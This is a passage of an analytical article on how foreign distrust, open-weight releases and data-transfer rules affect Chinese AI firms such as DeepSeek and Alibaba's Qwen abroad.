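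The best evidence that distrust hurts Chinese AI firms abroad is where their models succeed. They do very well on OpenRouter and among businesses that choose open models, where users can often keep their data out of China. They do much worse as chatbots on their developers' own websites. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Distrust could explain this pattern, but so could ChatGPT's two-year head start and the low prices that attract developers to Chinese models on OpenRouter.

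Cost evidently matters more than distrust to many private users, including in China. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that people there buy cheap access to Claude through unofficial resellers, even though the Ministry of State Security has warned that these services may keep their data or spy on them.

The claim that the law backfired is therefore partly right. The law gave foreign governments an official text to quote, and it makes DeepSeek's own service hard to defend to any customer with secrets to protect. But most of the privacy cases would have gone ahead without it, and repealing it wouldn't reassure many governments, since Chinese agencies have other ways to make a company cooperate.

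### Are Chinese companies closing their best models?

Alibaba is the clearest example so far, and the figures above suggest a business reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. A company that releases its best model openly lets Fireworks and other companies compete with it to serve that model. In the United States, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next flagship closed, partly because Chinese labs had learned from its open Llama models.

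DeepSeek published V4's weights in 2026, and both it and MiniMax have reportedly registered to keep releasing models openly, so one closed flagship does not yet show a trend toward closed models. But Chinese developers spend more on each new generation of models, which may make it harder for them to give the models away.

Foreign distrust would hurt Chinese AI firms much more if they stopped releasing their models' weights. A bank in Frankfurt can run an open Qwen model without trusting Alibaba with its data. To use the closed Qwen4-Max, it has to send its questions to servers that Alibaba controls, and if those questions contain customers' personal data, the bank also has to comply with the EU's rules on data transfers.
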